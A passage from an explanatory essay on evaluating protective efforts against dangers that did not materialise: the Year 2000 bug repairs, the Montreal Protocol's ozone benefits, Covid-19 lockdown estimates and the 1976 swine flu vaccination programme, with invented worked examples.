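Anderson noticed in the late 1990s that British companies such as BT and Unilever were each spending hundreds of millions of pounds on the Year 2000 bug while their counterparts in Korea and the Czech Republic were doing nothing. Both groups could have been right if the British companies' work protected the others, but Anderson reasoned that one group had to be wrong, since they used similar equipment.

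This could happen in several ways. In 1996 it cost $1 to $2 to repair a line of code on a large business computer, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead, Thomas reports, automated tools cut it to a few cents, so organisations that started late could catch up cheaply. Suppliers also corrected their products for all their customers at once, and The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* credits these patches with protecting the unprepared. Capers Jones, a software researcher, adds in *How the Internet Reduced Y2K Damages* (2000) that repair teams shared lists of faults and solutions online. He thought there might have been at least ten times as many problems without the internet, but he gave no data for this figure.

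The Senate committee gave further reasons to doubt that countries and organisations had been as unprepared as they seemed. Multinational companies had repaired their own foreign sites and pressed the countries around them to do the same. Many countries and organisations had set their clocks back, which only postponed the problem. The evidence of failures was also incomplete, because companies and governments had no incentive to report them. Thirty-two countries, including Germany and Australia, told the International Y2K Cooperation Center that they had had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported some there. According to the Deseret News, the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, told the Senate that people abroad had later denied known problems out of embarrassment.

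Italy also spent more than its reputation suggests. Thomas quotes 1999 spending figures from the research firm International Data Corporation, which the Cooperation Center divided by the number of telephone lines in each country, a rough measure of how much technology it had. Spending came to about $195 a line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela, so Italy spent about half as much per line as the United States, at least in that year. Italy had probably spent less in earlier years, which would make the gap wider over the whole period. Robin Guenier, who ran Taskforce 2000, a British body set up to raise awareness of the bug, argued in *Y2K aftermath* (2000) that large Italian and Spanish companies had not ignored the problem, even if their governments had said little about it.

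An invented example shows how spillovers can mislead an evaluator. Suppose two countries have 1,000 companies each, and 200 in each country would suffer a failure if nobody anywhere made repairs. The first country spends heavily, and only 10 of its companies fail. Its suppliers also send the corrected software to customers in the second country, which spends almost nothing, and 20 companies fail there. The first country's spending has prevented 190 failures at home and 180 in the second country, but a critic who compares the two countries will conclude that it prevented only 10.

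The critic's figure of 10 fewer failures is still the right estimate of what a third country would gain by spending heavily itself, if it knows that the suppliers will correct their products anyway. Comparing protected and less protected countries can therefore help one country decide what to spend, even when it is a bad way to estimate the value of the effort as a whole.

### Quiggin's answers

Quiggin considered most of these objections in 2005. Some people had suggested that countries such as Italy escaped because they depended less on computers. He accepted this for very poor countries but called it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He added that if old mainframe programs were the problem, countries with less advanced technology should have suffered the most. His answer is fair for Italy but less convincing for Russia and eastern Europe, where Guenier thought people were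 also more used to coping when things went wrong.

He also doubted that late starters could have "piggybacked" on American work, because the official account had stressed the need to check vast numbers of individual devices. An Italian factory could not learn from American checks whether its own controllers worked. The objection is weaker for standard software, which a supplier can correct once for everybody. Programs that a company had written or altered for itself fall between individual devices and standard software. Anderson's bank had modified its accounting package so heavily that it had to remove most of the changes before it could install the supplier's corrected version.

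Defenders of the repairs sometimes weaken their case. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Columbia Engineering that there was "no one fix" and that every program and database had needed separate attention. If that were true of all software, repairs in one country could have done little for another, and Italy's quiet New Year would be strong evidence against the danger. Repairs made abroad can explain why Italian users of standard packages were safe, but a company running programs no one else used must have repaired them itself, set its clocks back, or had faults that did little harm.

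Quiggin asked why Australia had not piggybacked too, if piggybacking had worked. Australia used a great deal of foreign software and could have waited for cheaper tools. Thomas and the Senate committee, who both stressed how much the late starters had gained, have no obvious reply. Still, not everybody could have waited, because somebody had to pay for the tools and press the suppliers for corrections.

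The President's Council had explained the lack of reports from small businesses by saying that firms tend not to report problems they fix quickly. Quiggin took this as evidence for his own side, replying that these firms had then successfully used fix on failure. He was right about the failures that matter most here, since a blackout, unlike a faulty invoice, can't be hidden. A fault like the one in PathLAN is different, because the people responsible may not know about it.

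Anderson's comparison of two water companies avoids some of these difficulties. His local company was spending about £30 million on the bug, while a similar company in the north of England was spending about one per cent of that. Both worked under the same laws and in the same language, and the industry had only recently been privatised, so he found it hard to believe that their systems differed enough to explain the gap. The Senate committee's list of British failures includes no water company. The northern company may have benefited from its neighbours' work or caught up late, but the gap suggests that at least one company had badly misjudged what it needed to spend.

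### What it cost, and who checked

No common method existed for counting the cost, and the estimates vary widely.

| Where | Estimate | Who made it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $8.34 billion | Office of Management and Budget | Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem |
| United States | About $100 billion | Department of Commerce | The same |
| United States | $134 billion | International Data Corporation | The same |
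| United States | $150–225 billion | Gartner Group | The same |
| Britain | Over £20 billion | Not stated | Guenier |
| Australia | A$12 billion | Australian government | Quiggin |
| World | $320 billion | International Data Corporation | Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem |
| World | $500 billion | A *Newsweek* journalist | The same |
| World | $300–500 billion | Not stated | Thomas |

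Thomas warns that the world total is "not well evidenced", and Quiggin suspects that the Australian figure is too high, since the national government's programme cost only A$544 million. The totals also overstate the cost of the repairs, because they include new equipment that organisations would have bought within a few years anyway. The US Department of Commerce described some of the spending as investment "shifting forward". Other purchases were a waste. Thomas recalls suppliers who wanted customers to replace equipment and so refused to certify it, even though they knew it had never contained a clock.

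Despite the money spent on Year 2000 repairs, little was done to find out what they had achieved. Quiggin found that Australia's official account was a 17-page report that did not attempt to weigh costs against benefits, and that the American one, at about 30 pages, mostly summarized the activities of the President's Council. *Y2k “Seven Months After”*, an essay from the summer of 2000, complained that scientists had not investigated the problem comprehensively before or after the date. *Comparing expectations to actual events*, by Backus and colleagues (2001), is a modest exception. It compares their mid-1998 forecast of how the bug might affect a technology company with what happened, but it assesses only the accuracy of that forecast and does not put a value on the repairs.

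Later accounts consist largely of memories. Archives of IT, for example, has drawn on more than 150 interviews with people who helped to develop British computing. They know what they repaired but seldom know what happened in organisations that repaired nothing. Quiggin's retrospective after twenty-five years still finds almost no serious peer-reviewed research on how severe the problem was or whether a cheaper response would have worked.

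The retrospective helps explain why the argument has lasted. People dealt with different systems, and each was probably right about the ones they knew. Quiggin accepts that for programmers in large organisations the bug was a major problem and the repairs were a success. He had been on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports and had no systems that depended critically on dates, yet it received advice to check everything down to the microwave ovens. A small business owner who had to pay an instant expert saw the bug differently again.

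### A verdict for each kind of system

The case for the repairs is strongest for the financial and administrative software of large organisations. The mechanism of the fault is beyond dispute, companies saw it in tests and in real failures before 2000, and some users who had not installed a repair had failures afterwards. Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?* quotes Frank Petersmark, head of information technology at the insurer Amerisure, who had "no question" that the code his company examined would have failed. He had his own spending to defend, but he had also seen the code. The repairs therefore very likely prevented many failures.

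It is less clear how much harm those failures would have done. Replying to a reader worried about miscalculated capital gains taxes, Quiggin argues that such programs go wrong all the time and people correct them later. That works for one bank with one error, but it would have worked less well for a bank whose deposit and current accounts all failed within a few months, when every other bank was looking for the same programmers. Repairing such core systems in advance was justified, as was checking any program whose errors could harm people unnoticed, but the evidence does not justify treating every report and spreadsheet the same way.

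Only a small minority of embedded chips were at real risk, mostly those in equipment that kept track of dates. It was worth checking a sample, which showed that the early estimates were wrong, but not worth replacing devices without checking them. The Year 2000 effort deserves little credit for the chips that kept working.

Small firms could mostly wait without serious harm. The Senate committee lists computer problems at more than 15% of small businesses in France and cites surveys in which about 5% of private firms in Britain had failures. The two figures cover different groups, so we can't use them to judge whether British firms gained anything by preparing more. Neither country reported a wave of closures. Waiting worked partly because a correction was often available by the time a firm needed one. Paul Ingevaldson, a former Ace Hardware executive, told Columbia Engineering that when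 the new year reached Saipan, in the western Pacific, the customer display at an Ace store there showed 1900, and the company sent a correction to all its stores before midnight reached the United States. A small firm that didn't belong to such a chain depended on its software supplier instead, so part of the credit for its easy New Year may belong to other customers who had demanded repairs earlier.

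The weakest claim is that failures would have cascaded from one organisation to another until essential services collapsed. Quiggin quotes John Koskinen as saying that experts had convinced him that without further work "the world as we knew it would end". No test could show this, because nobody could set the clocks forward across the whole economy. Thomas gives two reasons why the collapse did not happen. The largest companies had repaired the systems that linked their supply chains, for which the repair effort would deserve credit. But organisations also turned out to depend on one another less tightly than people had feared, so the danger had been smaller than it looked. He also admits that suppliers, consultants and campaigners had exaggerated the danger.

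Earlier evidence supported the second reason. Companies that sold backup computers had claimed for years that the average firm could not survive long without its systems. In the early 1990s an IRA bomb at Bishopsgate destroyed the systems of hundreds of London firms, and some banks could not reach their data for days. Anderson notes that nobody reported a firm going out of business. The bomb is an imperfect guide to the Year 2000 problem because firms elsewhere were unharmed and could help, whereas the date change threatened every firm at once.

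In July 1998 Anderson estimated that there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption in Britain, such as a power cut lasting more than two days, and stressed that this was only an order of magnitude. Repairs were already under way, so he was estimating something closer to the risk that would remain after repairs than to the risk without them. By December 1999 he thought the remaining risks to the British economy and public safety were minor. Without any repairs, banking or government payments could plausibly have been disrupted for days or weeks. The evidence gives no good reason to believe that the repairs prevented the collapse of society, and it is too thin to put a number on the probability that they prevented a lesser national disaster.

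## Modelling the world without the protection: ozone and Covid-19

An evaluator of the Year 2000 repairs could at least look at companies and countries that had done little. But some efforts protect everybody at once, leaving no unprotected group for comparison, so an evaluator has to model the world without them. One well-known effort of this kind is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricts the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

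### One ozone layer

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that damages DNA and causes skin cancer. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and aerosol sprays from the 1930s. CFCs circulate in the lower atmosphere for decades without reacting, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026). When they reach the upper stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine.

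The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. It then gives up that atom to a free oxygen atom, which makes more ordinary oxygen and leaves the chlorine as it was at the start:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

One chlorine atom can repeat this cycle thousands of times before it reacts with something else and forms a more stable compound.

The loss is much faster over Antarctica. In winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the stable chlorine compounds back into reactive ones, and when the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys much of the ozone within weeks. The "ozone hole" is the area where ozone falls below 220 Dobson units. A layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level equals 100 units.

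CFCs last so long that winds spread them around the whole planet. A country that banned them in 1980 would have had almost as much chlorine above it as one that did not, so comparing the two would have shown no benefit from the ban. Spillovers also distorted the comparison between Italy and the United States in the Year 2000 case, but with CFCs the spillover is nearly total.

The ozone hole did appear, but the larger catastrophe, a severe loss of ozone over the whole world, including the places where most people live, did not happen.

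### A world with 3% growth

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, simulated what they called the "world avoided". They assumed that nobody ever regulated CFCs and similar chemicals and that production grew by 3% a year. At that rate, production would have been more than two and a half times its 1987 level by 2020 and about ten times that level by 2065.

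Their model calculated the chemistry, the absorption of sunlight and the movement of the air together, so that a change in one affected the others. Ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, so when ozone disappears, the air cools and the winds change, and both changes affect how fast the remaining ozone disappears.

In the simulated world without ozone protection, 17% of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. Severe losses at the poles lasted all year instead of occurring only in spring. In the northern mid-latitudes, where most Europeans and North Americans live, summer levels of the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn more than doubled by 2060.

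In the simulation, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stayed constant until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero by 2058. Newman and colleagues traced the collapse to stronger upward movement of air in the tropics, which cooled the region until reactions like those in the Antarctic ozone hole could begin there. A simple extrapolation from the first seventy years of the simulation would have missed the collapse.

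The estimate for 2020 is more reliable than the one for 2065, which depends on chlorine levels far higher than any ever measured. Chipperfield and colleagues stayed closer to observed conditions in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (2015). Using recorded weather, they estimated that the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013 without the treaty.

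Estimates of lives saved need further assumptions. In *Skin cancer risks avoided by the Montreal Protocol* (2013), van Dijk and colleagues calculated that the treaty would be preventing about two million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030. That figure depends on how much time people would have spent in the sun. If the midday sun had become much more dangerous, many people would presumably have stayed indoors or covered up. This would have prevented some cancers, but having to avoid the sun would itself have been a harm.

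### Why the chemistry is credible

Early predictions of ozone loss were poor. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone, and the US National Academy of Sciences then published a series of estimates of the eventual loss if production stayed level. These fell from about 16% in 1979 to 2–4% in 1984 as chemists revised the reaction rates. An evaluator relying on the 1984 figure would have expected a treaty to achieve very little.

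In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over its Halley station was thinning sharply each spring. NASA gives the lowest value in the hole as 194 Dobson units in 1979, 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994. Existing models had not predicted losses this severe, because they left out the reactions on cloud particles.

Scientists had three main explanations for the hole, and each implied a different mix of gases inside it. If the sun's activity was responsible, the hole should have contained unusually large amounts of nitrogen oxides. If winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, the hole should have contained more of the other gases found at lower altitudes. If chlorine was responsible, the hole should have contained large amounts of chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the cycle above. In August and September 1987, a research aircraft flew into the hole from Punta Arenas in Chile and measured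 these gases. Nitrogen oxides were low, the air had been sinking, and chlorine monoxide rose steeply where ozone fell.

Laboratory measurements of the reaction rates supported the same explanation. None of this evidence depended on what happened after the treaty, so an evaluator can use it to predict the effect of CFCs without assuming that the treaty worked. The measurements are good evidence that the danger was real, but they cannot explain why governments chose to act, because the treaty was adopted on 16 September 1987, while the aircraft was still flying.

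The treaty later provided another test, because chlorine levels began to fall. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the amount of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared. If chlorine caused the damage, ozone should be recovering.

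The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to whether the Montreal Protocol is working, because a colder and more stable polar vortex makes a larger hole. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026). But the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because an unusually strong vortex prolonged the ozone destruction, according to NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency.

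Wang, Solomon and colleagues (*Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, 2025) tried to separate the treaty's effect from the weather with a method that climate scientists had developed to find the causes of warming. Falling levels of ozone-depleting chemicals should raise ozone more in some months and at some heights than in others. Greenhouse gases should leave a different pattern, and weather can produce patterns by chance. The team simulated all three effects and compared them with observations since 2005. The observations closely matched the pattern expected from the decline in ozone-depleting chemicals. In *Detection and attribution in stratospheric ozone recovery*, Wang reports 95% confidence that natural variability alone did not produce the observed pattern. Solomon told MIT News that earlier evidence of recovery had been largely qualitative.

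Some evidence is less encouraging. Kessenich and colleagues argued in *Potential drivers of the recent large Antarctic ozone holes* (2023) that ozone in the middle of the October hole had fallen by about a quarter since 2004. Several other groups have found a continuing decline in the lower stratosphere outside the polar regions, which they link to changes in circulation. These findings make it harder to say when the ozone layer will recover, but they do not cast doubt on the evidence that chlorine destroys ozone.

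The last full scientific assessment under the treaty, from 2022, projected that if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). In November 2026, an ABC Audio report published by The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade, but long-term recovery* (2026), put the hole's recovery slightly later, in the 2070s.

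### What would people have emitted?

What would have happened without the treaty depends on both human behaviour and physics, because we need to know how much CFC people would have emitted and what those emissions would have done to the ozone layer. Newman and colleagues used a detailed model of the physical effects but only assumed 3% growth in emissions.

Paul Newman told NOAA that the 2026 ozone hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger than its maximum of 10.5 million if ozone-depleting chemicals had been as common as at their peak in 2000. This comparison is purely physical. It is not a prediction that levels would have stayed at the peak without the treaty, and it leaves out any growth that the treaty had already prevented before 2000.

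The assumption of 3% growth was modest, since CFC production had grown much faster than that before 1974. It is reasonable for the first years after 1987, but extending it to 2065 means assuming that governments and companies would have kept increasing production of the chemicals destroying the ozone layer even as two-thirds of it disappeared. They would have been more likely to stop as the damage grew worse.

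In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (1997), the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler questioned the Montreal Protocol's effect by studying the cuts that 61 countries made in CFC emissions in the late 1980s. The treaty only came into force in 1989, starting with a freeze at 1986 levels, followed by a 20% cut from 1993 and a 50% cut from 1998. Many countries had already cut their emissions by more than it required.

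Murdoch and Sandler tested whether these early cuts fitted a model in which each country acts only in its own interest, taking other countries' actions as given. In this model, a country reduces its emissions until a further cut would cost more than the extra ozone is worth to it. Richer countries should then make larger cuts, because they can afford more protection. The data fitted the model, and Murdoch and Sandler concluded that the treaty may have been more symbolic than cooperative, recording cuts that countries were ready to make anyway.

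The argument is plausible for the United States, which banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978 without a treaty. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites an estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that complying with the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer. The same cuts would have brought the country about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country had taken part, so a government that believed these figures had good reason to act alone.

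However, companies' behaviour in the late 1980s was not entirely voluntary. Governments were negotiating the treaty in 1986 and 1987, and companies could see that restrictions were coming. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and revived it in 1986. A company that starts replacing a product because it expects a ban is responding to the ban, even if it acts before the ban takes effect.

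The early cuts were also the easiest. Replacing the gas in spray cans was cheap, and some electronics firms saved money when they stopped using CFCs to clean circuit boards. Replacing the coolant in refrigerators was harder. Governments strengthened the treaty in London in 1990 and in Copenhagen in 1992, so that it required rich countries to stop producing CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Evidence about cuts made by 1989 is a poor guide to whether countries would have completed these later, more expensive steps without the treaty.

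The economist Scott Barrett explained in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) how the treaty could have changed what countries did. It banned members from trading CFCs, and some products containing them, with non-members. Without this ban, production could have moved to countries outside the treaty. Staying out also meant losing more trade as more countries joined, so once most of the large markets were inside, the remaining countries had a reason to join even if they cared little about ozone. From 1990 a fund also paid developing countries the extra cost of complying, which helped to bring in China and India.

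Barrett's earlier paper, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), supports part of the sceptics' case. It showed that a treaty without outside enforcement tends to attract many members only when they gain little more from cooperating than from acting separately, so wide membership alone is weak evidence that a treaty achieved much. Barrett later argued that trade measures change this result because they punish countries for staying out. It is hard to show how much this threat mattered, since a successful threat is rarely carried out and few countries stayed out long enough to test it.

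Global emissions of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam, rose unexpectedly after 2012. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Rigby and colleagues traced a large part of the rise to that region. Emissions fell again after the discovery became public and the authorities acted. Decades after substitutes became available, some producers still preferred CFCs when they thought nobody was watching. This is some evidence against the view that the whole world would have given up CFCs voluntarily.

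Legal emissions have also been a problem. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because its negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that emissions from this use are now slowing the recovery. An estimate of the treaty's benefit has to use actual emissions under the treaty, including leaks and violations.

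The evidence suggests that the treaty deserves little credit for the first cuts in rich countries, but much more for making the phase-out complete and worldwide. Without it, some rich countries would probably have cut their use substantially, while production continued to grow elsewhere. Governments might have agreed on a stronger treaty later, when the damage was worse.

Murdoch and Sandler's argument also reduces the treaty's credit more than that of the people who warned about CFCs. The voluntary cuts happened because scientists had discovered the danger and campaigners had publicised it. If the protective effort is defined as the whole response to the 1974 warning, it includes those cuts, and unrestricted growth is a better starting point for the counterfactual, at least until somebody else would have noticed the danger.

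### The same chemistry with different emissions

A simple example shows how much depends on the behavioural part. Suppose the world produces and releases one unit of CFCs a year, and every 10 units destroy 1% of the ozone layer. These figures are invented, and the example ignores the slow natural removal of CFCs. Under a treaty, production stays level for five years and then stops, so the world emits 5 units and loses 0.5% of its ozone. The table shows the result after 40 years under four assumptions about what would have happened without the treaty.

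| Without the treaty | Units emitted | Ozone lost | Loss the treaty prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production grows by 3% a year | 75.4 | 7.5% | 7.0 points |
| Production stays level | 40.0 | 4.0% | 3.5 points |
| Production grows by 3% a year until a later treaty stops it after 15 years | 18.6 | 1.9% | 1.4 points |
| Countries voluntarily cut production by 5% a year | 17.4 | 1.7% | 1.2 points |

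The chemistry is the same in every row, but the treaty deserves almost six times as much credit in the first row as in the last. An error in the chemistry could easily make less difference. For example, if every 10 units destroyed 1.2% of the ozone instead of 1%, each figure in the final column would rise by only a fifth.

An evaluator who can't decide between the rows can give each a probability. With probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%, in the order of the table, the expected loss prevented is about 3.1 points. If losing 3% of the ozone layer counts as a catastrophe, one happens only in the first two rows, so the baseline risk, p0, is 0.5. The hazard is certainly real and the treaty removes the risk completely, so the expected risk reduction and the probability that the treaty made the difference are both 0.5. That figure comes entirely from judgments about governments and companies,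 since the chemistry is not in doubt.

The later treaty in the third row is a backup, and leaving it out would make the first treaty look far more valuable. Even with this backup, ten more years without a treaty destroy an additional 1.4% of the ozone layer in the example. Real CFCs last for decades, so the damage would continue long after production had stopped.

### Three million deaths in eleven countries

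The behavioural part matters even more in an epidemic, because people can see the danger growing and protect themselves within days. In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020), Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that government measures had prevented about 3.1 million deaths (uncertainty range 2.8 to 3.5 million) in 11 European countries by 4 May 2020.

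They worked backwards from the number of deaths each day to the infections that must have occurred several weeks earlier. From these they estimated the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. They considered five measures: closing schools, isolating people who were ill, banning public events, encouraging social distancing and imposing a lockdown. In their model, R could fall only on the dates when governments introduced these measures. To calculate how many people would have died without the measures, they ran the model again with R kept at its initial value, except for the effect of growing immunity.

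Kristian Soltesz and colleagues criticised this design in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19* (2020). Most countries introduced all five measures within a few weeks. If R could change only on those dates, the model had to attribute any fall in transmission to one of the measures, even if people had begun to stay at home for other reasons. Lockdown usually came last, and the model attributed most of the fall to it. Transmission also fell in Sweden, which had no lockdown, and there the model attributed much of the fall to the ban on public events, which seemed to have had little effect in the other countries.

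Soltesz and colleagues ran the original code under different assumptions and concluded that the data could not show how effective each measure had been. They still called it indisputable that the measures had helped to slow the virus.

In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2021), the statistician Simon Wood tested the assumption about dates by estimating the course of infections without requiring it to change when a measure began. He found that infections were probably already declining in Britain before the full lockdown of March 2020. The model used by Flaxman and colleagues produced the same result when he relaxed its assumptions about R. If so, lockdown could not have started the decline, but this does not show that people acted entirely on their own, because Britain already had other measures and official advice in place.

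In *Effect estimates of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions are non-robust and highly model-dependent* (2021), Chin and colleagues compared this model with others from the same Imperial College team. When R depended on data about people's movements, lockdown appeared to have had little or no benefit, because R was usually already low when lockdown began. This may underestimate lockdown's effect, since a government that announces a lockdown for Monday may cause people to stay at home on Saturday, just as DuPont began to look for substitutes before the treaty existed.

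American evidence suggests that many people would have changed their behaviour even without lockdowns. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone data to compare visits to businesses on either side of county and state borders, where people faced a similar epidemic under different rules. Visits fell by 60%, but legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall. The proportion may be different for infections in Italy or Spain, because people also catch viruses outside businesses and European lockdowns differed from American stay-at-home orders.

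In their published reply to Soltesz and colleagues, Flaxman and colleagues defended their finding that lockdown had a large effect. They had already acknowledged in their original paper that it was hard to separate measures introduced so close together, and that the calculation without measures was only illustrative. They expected that R would have fallen to some extent without government action, so their figure of three million was probably too high. But they had not counted the additional deaths that would have occurred if hospitals had become overwhelmed.

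Because infections multiply, a moderate mistake about behaviour can produce a very large mistake about deaths. Suppose, in another invented example, that 1,000 people catch a virus this week and each infection leads to R new ones a week later.

| What people do | R | New infections in the fourth week after this one |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes their behaviour | 3.0 | 81,000 |
| People are careful without any orders | 1.5 | About 5,060 |
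| The government imposes strict measures | 0.8 | About 410 |

The measures prevent about 80,600 infections in that week if nobody would otherwise have reacted, but only about 4,650 if people would have been careful anyway. A calculation that ignores voluntary caution therefore overstates their effect that week by a factor of more than 17. The measures are still worth having, because without them R would be 1.5 and the epidemic would keep growing.

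The estimate by Flaxman and colleagues is easier to defend as the combined effect of everything people did to avoid infection, whether or not a government had told them to. Few people doubt that these efforts saved a very large number of lives. How much of the effect to credit to government orders, and to lockdowns in particular, remains uncertain.

People had a stronger reason to protect themselves from the virus than from the loss of ozone. Staying at home in March 2020 immediately reduced a person's own risk of infection, whereas someone who gave up spray cans in 1987 bore all the inconvenience and got almost none of the benefit, which was spread across the world. Assuming that behaviour would have stayed the same is therefore more reasonable for CFCs than for Covid-19, at least in the early years and for countries too small to affect the ozone layer by themselves.

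### Checking such a model

An evaluator should first ask whether anyone has measured the mechanism separately from the outcome the model is supposed to explain. Chemists measured in laboratories how fast chlorine destroys ozone, and instruments on the aircraft detected the predicted gases in the ozone hole. Virologists knew that fewer contacts meant fewer infections, but Flaxman and colleagues had to estimate the effect of each measure from the same deaths they were trying to explain. Comparing 11 countries did not solve this, because most of them had introduced similar measures at about the same time.

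The model should also have made predictions that could have turned out wrong. Ozone recovery provided such a test, because the observed pattern could have looked more like the effect of greenhouse gases or of chance. Fitting past data well is a much weaker test, since several models may fit equally well and still give different estimates of what would have happened without the effort. Researchers can check for this problem by giving the model false dates for the measures. If it fits the data just as well and estimates that measures on those dates saved lives, its original results are weak evidence of what the real measures did. Even a model that passes such tests may be unreliable far outside the conditions in which it was tested, such as at the chlorine levels that Newman and colleagues assumed for the 2060s.

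The assumed path of behaviour needs its own evidence. For CFCs, this could include earlier trends in production, the price of substitutes, what companies were planning before they expected a treaty, and what countries did when they thought nobody was checking. The path should allow people to respond as the danger grows, and the evaluator should publish results for several paths, particularly if somebody's funding depends on the answer. Keeping the period short also helps. In the model without a treaty, the world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020, which is enough to show that unrestrained growth would have been disastrous without assuming that nobody would have responded for another 45 years.

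## Recognising a false alarm: swine flu in 1976 and recombinant DNA

Some warnings are false alarms, meaning that the harm would probably not have come even if nobody had done anything. The dangers of CFCs and Covid-19 were real, since CFCs destroy ozone and Covid-19 was already killing people when governments acted. In two well-documented false alarms from the 1970s, the American government tried to vaccinate the whole country against a flu pandemic that never arrived, and biologists stopped some of their own experiments because they feared creating new diseases.

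### The outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, fell ill with respiratory infections. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Some of the men had the Victoria strain of flu, which was common at the time, but in February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine flu in four others, including the man who had died. Investigators eventually found that swine flu had made 13 men sick and infected up to 500 recruits.

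Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) wrote *The Swine Flu Affair* for Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977. They explain why the virus worried the experts. It had passed from person to person, which nobody had seen it do on this scale since the 1920s. Few people under 50 were likely to have any immunity. Its surface proteins differed from those of the flu then in circulation, and similar changes in 1957 and 1968 had led to pandemics. It was also related to the virus blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans.

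Health officials then looked for swine flu among civilians near Fort Dix, in other army camps and abroad. By March they had found no human cases without a link to pigs.

### How a possibility became a prediction

The CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, although the influenza specialist Edwin Kilbourne thought one very likely. They did not compare these figures at the meeting, or clearly separate the chance that the virus would spread from the chance that it would be as deadly as the 1918 flu. If each chance was 2%, the chance of both was 1 in 2,500.

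After the meeting, David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote a memorandum describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and mentioning the deaths of 1918. Two days after Sencer finished it, David Mathews, the health secretary, told the budget director that projections showed the virus would kill a million Americans.

Officials who asked how likely a pandemic was were told that the probability was "unknown". In July President Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the senior health official under Mathews, whether anything had changed since March. Cooper replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists had become less worried as months passed without new cases, but Neustadt and Fineberg point out that a probability given only as "unknown" could not be revised downward.

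An evaluator judging the forecasts should therefore assess the advisers' private odds separately from what officials wrote. An adviser who gave a 20% chance of a pandemic also gave an 80% chance that there would be none, so the absence of a pandemic is only slight evidence that 2% was the better estimate, but it does show that Mathews's forecast was wrong.

### Forty million vaccinations

On 24 March Ford asked Congress for $135 million to make enough vaccine for every American. Trials then showed that a single dose worked badly for children, and insurers refused to cover the manufacturers. Congress moved to take over the legal risk in August, after an unexplained disease killed people who had attended a convention in Pennsylvania. For four days officials thought it might be swine flu. It was Legionnaires' disease, but by then the bill was well advanced.

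Vaccination began on 1 October. By 16 December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any previous flu season. Some small states vaccinated 80% of their adults, while others vaccinated no more than 10%.

On 11 October three people over 70 died soon after injections at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended vaccination. The CDC replied that about 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die each day, so some were bound to die shortly after an injection.

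The evidence about Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing and occasionally fatal illness, was harder to dismiss. In late November a health officer in Minnesota reported several cases in recently vaccinated people, and more reports followed from Alabama and New Jersey. CDC staff surveyed neurologists in 11 states and found signs that the illness was more common among vaccinated people. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. By January the estimated risk for a vaccinated person was about 1 in 105,000 for the illness, eleven times the risk without vaccination, and 1 in 2 million for death. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would mean about 380 cases and 20 deaths, a few of which would have happened anyway.

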